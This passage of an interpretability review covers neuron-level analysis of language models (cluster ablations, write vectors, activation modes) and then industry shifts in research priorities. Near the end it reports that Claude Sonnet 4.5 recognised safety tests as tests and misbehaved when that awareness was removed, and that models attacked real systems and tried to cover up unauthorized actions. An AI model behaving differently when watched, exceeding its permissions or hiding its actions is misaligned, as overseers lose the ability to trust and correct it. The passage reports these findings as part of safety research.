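| Say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| **Mean** | **0.78** | **0.77** | **0.65** | **0.81** |

ADAG did about as well as the expert on inputs and clearly better on outputs. However, it wrote 20 descriptions of each kind and kept the one with the highest score, which gives it an advantage when the same score decides the comparison. For inputs, raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 improved the scores substantially. The scores also measure only how well a description predicts a group's behaviour on questions about state capitals, and the same neurons may do something else in other texts.

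### Removing ADAG's clusters

The researchers then ran the full process without hand-made groups and set each cluster's activations to zero. This is a fairer test than the earlier steering because nobody chose the neurons or the strength of the intervention for each group. The next table shows the results for three of the questions, whose correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. The names in quotation marks are ADAG's labels.

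| Cluster removed | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
| Cluster for a city in the state and the state itself | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% | Sacramento 89.1% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |
| "State name bias" | Austin 94.1% | Sacramento 74.2% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |
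| Typical result for other clusters | Austin about 96% | Sacramento about 94% | Georgia about 63%, Atlanta about 34% |

The evidence for the second step, from state to capital, is consistent across the three questions. Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the model almost always names the correct state instead of its capital.

The evidence for the first step is less consistent. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster nearly halved the probability of "Austin". The main replacements were "Oklahoma" and, at 11.8%, "Atlanta". If "Oklahoma" is the start of "Oklahoma City", as it may be, both replacements are capitals of other states, as in the earlier experiments. But removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster hardly changed the probability of "Sacramento". Other neurons may also represent California, or the model may rely more on a shortcut for that question.

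The intact model probably gets the Atlanta question wrong, since removing most clusters leaves "Georgia" ahead of "Atlanta". Removing the "state name bias" cluster puts "Atlanta" first, so the model seems to have the information needed to answer correctly, but neurons that promote state names outweigh those that promote capitals.

ADAG's labels can be less reliable on unfamiliar behaviours. Arora and colleagues applied it to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. With no clusters removed, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses. Removing a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect", which responds to "pills", raised this to 88%, although 21% of the responses were then incoherent. Removing another cluster, labelled "urgent medication reminders", reduced harmful advice to zero. The researchers think this cluster helps the model follow instructions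 in general, despite its label.

### What the graph leaves out

The nodes in these graphs are neurons, input tokens and candidate next tokens. Attention heads appear only as fixed connections between them. Suppose neuron $i$ fires at "Dallas", position $s$, and a head carries its output to a later neuron $j$ at the last position, $t$. If we ignore normalisation and treat neuron $j$ as having a single read vector $r_j$, the contribution to its input is

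$$a_i\,A_{t,s}\;r_j\cdot W_OW_V\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the first neuron's write vector and $A_{t,s}$ is the head's attention from the last position to "Dallas". An edge in the graph adds up such contributions over the heads between the two neurons, so it doesn't show which head did the work. The tracing method also treats $A_{t,s}$ as a constant, so a neuron gets no credit for making the head attend to "Dallas".

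In the agreement task, this leaves out much of the difficulty. For "The secretary near the cars", a graph can show that information about "secretary" reached the last position, but not why the heads attended to that noun rather than the more recent "cars". In smaller models, Marks and colleagues found learned features that detect where a phrase like "near the cars" begins and ends, and help move the subject's number to the verb. If neurons in Llama do this by directing a head's attention, the graph will not show their role.

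The faithfulness scores don't reflect this omission, because the researchers ablated only neurons when they tested a neuron circuit. All the heads ran in both the circuit and the baseline. A faithfulness close to 1 for 200 neurons therefore means that those neurons are nearly sufficient when all the heads are present, not that they could do the task with only a few heads.

Steering, by contrast, runs the original model, where changing a neuron can also change where later heads attend. A group's measured effect may therefore include effects on attention that its graph leaves out. Comparing the result with a second run that keeps the attention patterns fixed would show how large these effects are.

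Graphs of learned features have the same gap when they treat attention patterns as fixed, and Hanna and colleagues say these graphs often miss features relevant to attention. Neuronpedia now offers a tool for Qwen3-1.7B whose graphs include attention nodes, which are learned units rather than the model's original heads. For each node, the tool lists the features that contributed most to the query and the key, and so to the choice of position. Arora and colleagues suggest adding information about queries and keys to ADAG's profiles, but have not yet studied this for neurons.

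## Describing a neuron by what it writes

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 (L28 n2760) makes "John" more likely, which helps the model name both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at what activates the neuron might conclude that it does two unrelated jobs, because texts about hacking and texts about the Bible have little in common. Its automatic description covers only when it activates and doesn't mention John.

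*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this neuron to introduce a broader argument that many neurons look confusing when studied by what makes them fire, but much clearer when studied by what they add to the residual stream.

### Reading a write vector

Describing a neuron's output means finding out what its write vector $w$ does. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, which estimates what a small change to the stream generally makes a model more likely to say. Leaving out normalisation, it scores the tokens for a neuron in layer $\ell$ by

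$$W_U^\top J_\ell\,(\pm w),$$

where the sign is that of the neuron's activation.

The sign matters for the "John" neuron, which is gated like the others in Llama. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it writes in the direction $-w$. Positive activations occur only when the gate is closed, and they are usually small. Scoring the tokens for $+w$ would reverse the list and put "John" near the bottom.

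Part of the clarity of a neuron's outputs is built in, because a neuron can fire on any mixture of texts but has only one write vector. Its outputs therefore vary less than its inputs. Researchers still needed to find out whether each vector stands for something recognisable, since a single vector could raise the logits of "John" and "purple" together, with later parts of the model cancelling whichever word was wrong.

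### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap tested three common reasons for giving up on neurons as units of analysis. One is that a neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. They measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once, and found this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If the neurons in a circuit were typical of that sample, a circuit of 200 would contain at most about two such cases. The figure doesn't count neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because they never add both at once.

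Another objection is that models seem to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which is why the tuned lens trains a separate map for each layer. If this were true of neurons' outputs, researchers would need a new dictionary for every layer to interpret them. To check, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. Suppose a neuron normally adds its vector in layer 12. If adding the vector in layer 20 has much the same effect, the later parts of the model must process it in much the same way. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

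This fits the structure of the residual stream, where later components read the sum of everything written so far. If neurons in different layers use similar directions for the same concept, later components can check fewer directions to detect it.

The last objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But they found that the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Recall seems to use several paths, each of which a person can interpret. For the fourth Gospel, we might expect neurons for the Bible or the apostles to contribute alongside the "John" neuron.

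If several paths lead to the same answer, blocking one often leaves the answer unchanged, even when the neuron on that path has a clear and correct description. Failed interventions on single neurons, like those of Huang and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that the neurons can't be interpreted.

A list of promoted tokens describes some neurons better than others. It would reveal little about an entropy neuron or a neuron that suppresses an attention head, and the J-lens gives mostly noise for neurons in the early layers.

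### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

A neuron's write vector also doesn't show which later parts of the model use the neuron's output, and these can differ from one text to another. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire therefore described neurons by the circuits they take part in. For a given firing of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. They then clustered these small circuits into groups, which they call modes.

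Two firings can belong to the same mode even if the texts look unrelated, as long as the neuron interacts with the rest of the model in a similar way. By this standard, most neurons had either one mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others. The rest had only a few important modes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

One of their examples is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words end in the same three letters, which may be why they share a neuron. Similarly, one of the "say Austin" neurons in Llama responds to words ending in "un". A description that mentioned only Colorado would be right except in the rare cases when the text is about a tornado.

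Modes separate jobs that a neuron does on different occasions, but they are less suited to a neuron that does two jobs every time it fires. If a full-stop neuron promoted capital letters and helped count sentences each time it fired, all its firings would have similar circuits. Those firings would probably form one mode, whose description would have to mention both jobs.

### Predicting and simulating activations

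Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative passages were random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy, as it did for the 2023 descriptions of GPT-2 XL. A passage about Utah would be a harder test of a "Colorado" description than a random passage.

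A stricter test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, and measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron the simulation repaired. If $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the neuron, $L_{\text{simulated}}$ the loss with simulated activations and $L_{\text{best}}$ the loss when as much of the damage as possible has been restored, the score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{best}}}.$$

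The simulations scored 73%. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that could be restored, a typical simulation would restore about 0.006. This score gives most weight to the activations that affect the model's predictions, as does the stricter of the two scores that Bills and colleagues used.

The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the agents had found what raises a neuron's activation, though such text may push the activation well outside its normal range.

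### What strong activations leave out

The simulation score covers only strong activations. Goodfire's researchers found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the readable range is about 6% of each neuron's activations. They also found that stronger activations were more important to the model and easier to describe.

They set the weak activations aside because zeroing the weakest 92.2% raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability. A small average increase can still hide a large error on rare text. If the loss rose by 10 on one token in a thousand and stayed the same everywhere else, the average would rise by only 0.01.

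The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared MLP block, or expert, that is always on, plus a few experts that a router chooses for each token. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and all of the shared expert's neurons. As inneratom-ai pointed out, counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

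Routing may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there has few chances to fire on anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, in place of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, and inneratom-ai had not yet run the check there.

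### Are networks "already clean"?

A month before Goodfire's study, Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the "John" neuron's negative activations are one pole and its positive activations are the other. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

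Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later parts to use. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron uses that combination, and that the network was therefore not storing anything there. This argument depends on what happens after a neuron fires, as with the "John" neuron.

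He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had packed unrelated things together to save space.

When a network is short of neurons, superposition predicts that each neuron will represent more unrelated concepts, while branching predicts that each will represent a broader concept. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is good evidence for branching in image models. It is less certain that language models behave the same way, because they have to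 store far more separate facts.

Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too literally. It depends on the layer's depth, how one defines a single job, and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". Cammarata's tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

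Africa (2026) summarised the essay sympathetically in *David Africa's Shortform*, but called it highly speculative that readable neurons could be most of what interpretability needs, which is the most optimistic version of the essay's claim. Nobody has independently tested the 90% figure yet, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like Goodfire's depend on the texts used to get them. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post asks for tests on new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better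 than just reading the prompt does. A description such as "fires on text about Colorado" could pass every test in Goodfire's study and still fail this one.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, and expects models to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so it needs compression more, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites evidence from Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method for splitting up weight matrices found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

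If this is right, neurons could be readable even if the connections between them stay messy. Llama's subject-verb circuit, for example, needed few neurons but far too many edges for a person to read.

For a whole model, even the list of neurons would be long. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to stay within Goodfire's 2.9% limit.

### Why two large teams changed their priorities

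While some researchers were returning to neurons, two of the best-known interpretability teams moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team would instead work on practical safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the real aim.

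In the post's main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did not need to know which heads and neurons produced the awareness.

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 studying sparse autoencoders and was also disappointed by them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team got autoencoders to rebuild a model's activations more accurately, but could not tell how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few learned features to cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. The post doesn't rule out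 that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time. In the comments, one researcher objected that choosing work by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, whose uses are hard to foresee.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. The interpretability team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

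The reasons mostly concern urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and the team now spends considerable effort investigating why.

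These reasons don't depend on whether neurons are readable, and DeepMind's post came out almost a year before the new evidence. The two companies' criterion is usefulness, and some results now directly test how useful neurons are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, then used them for practical tasks without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

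Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of modified models with those of the originals. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. They then examined "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.
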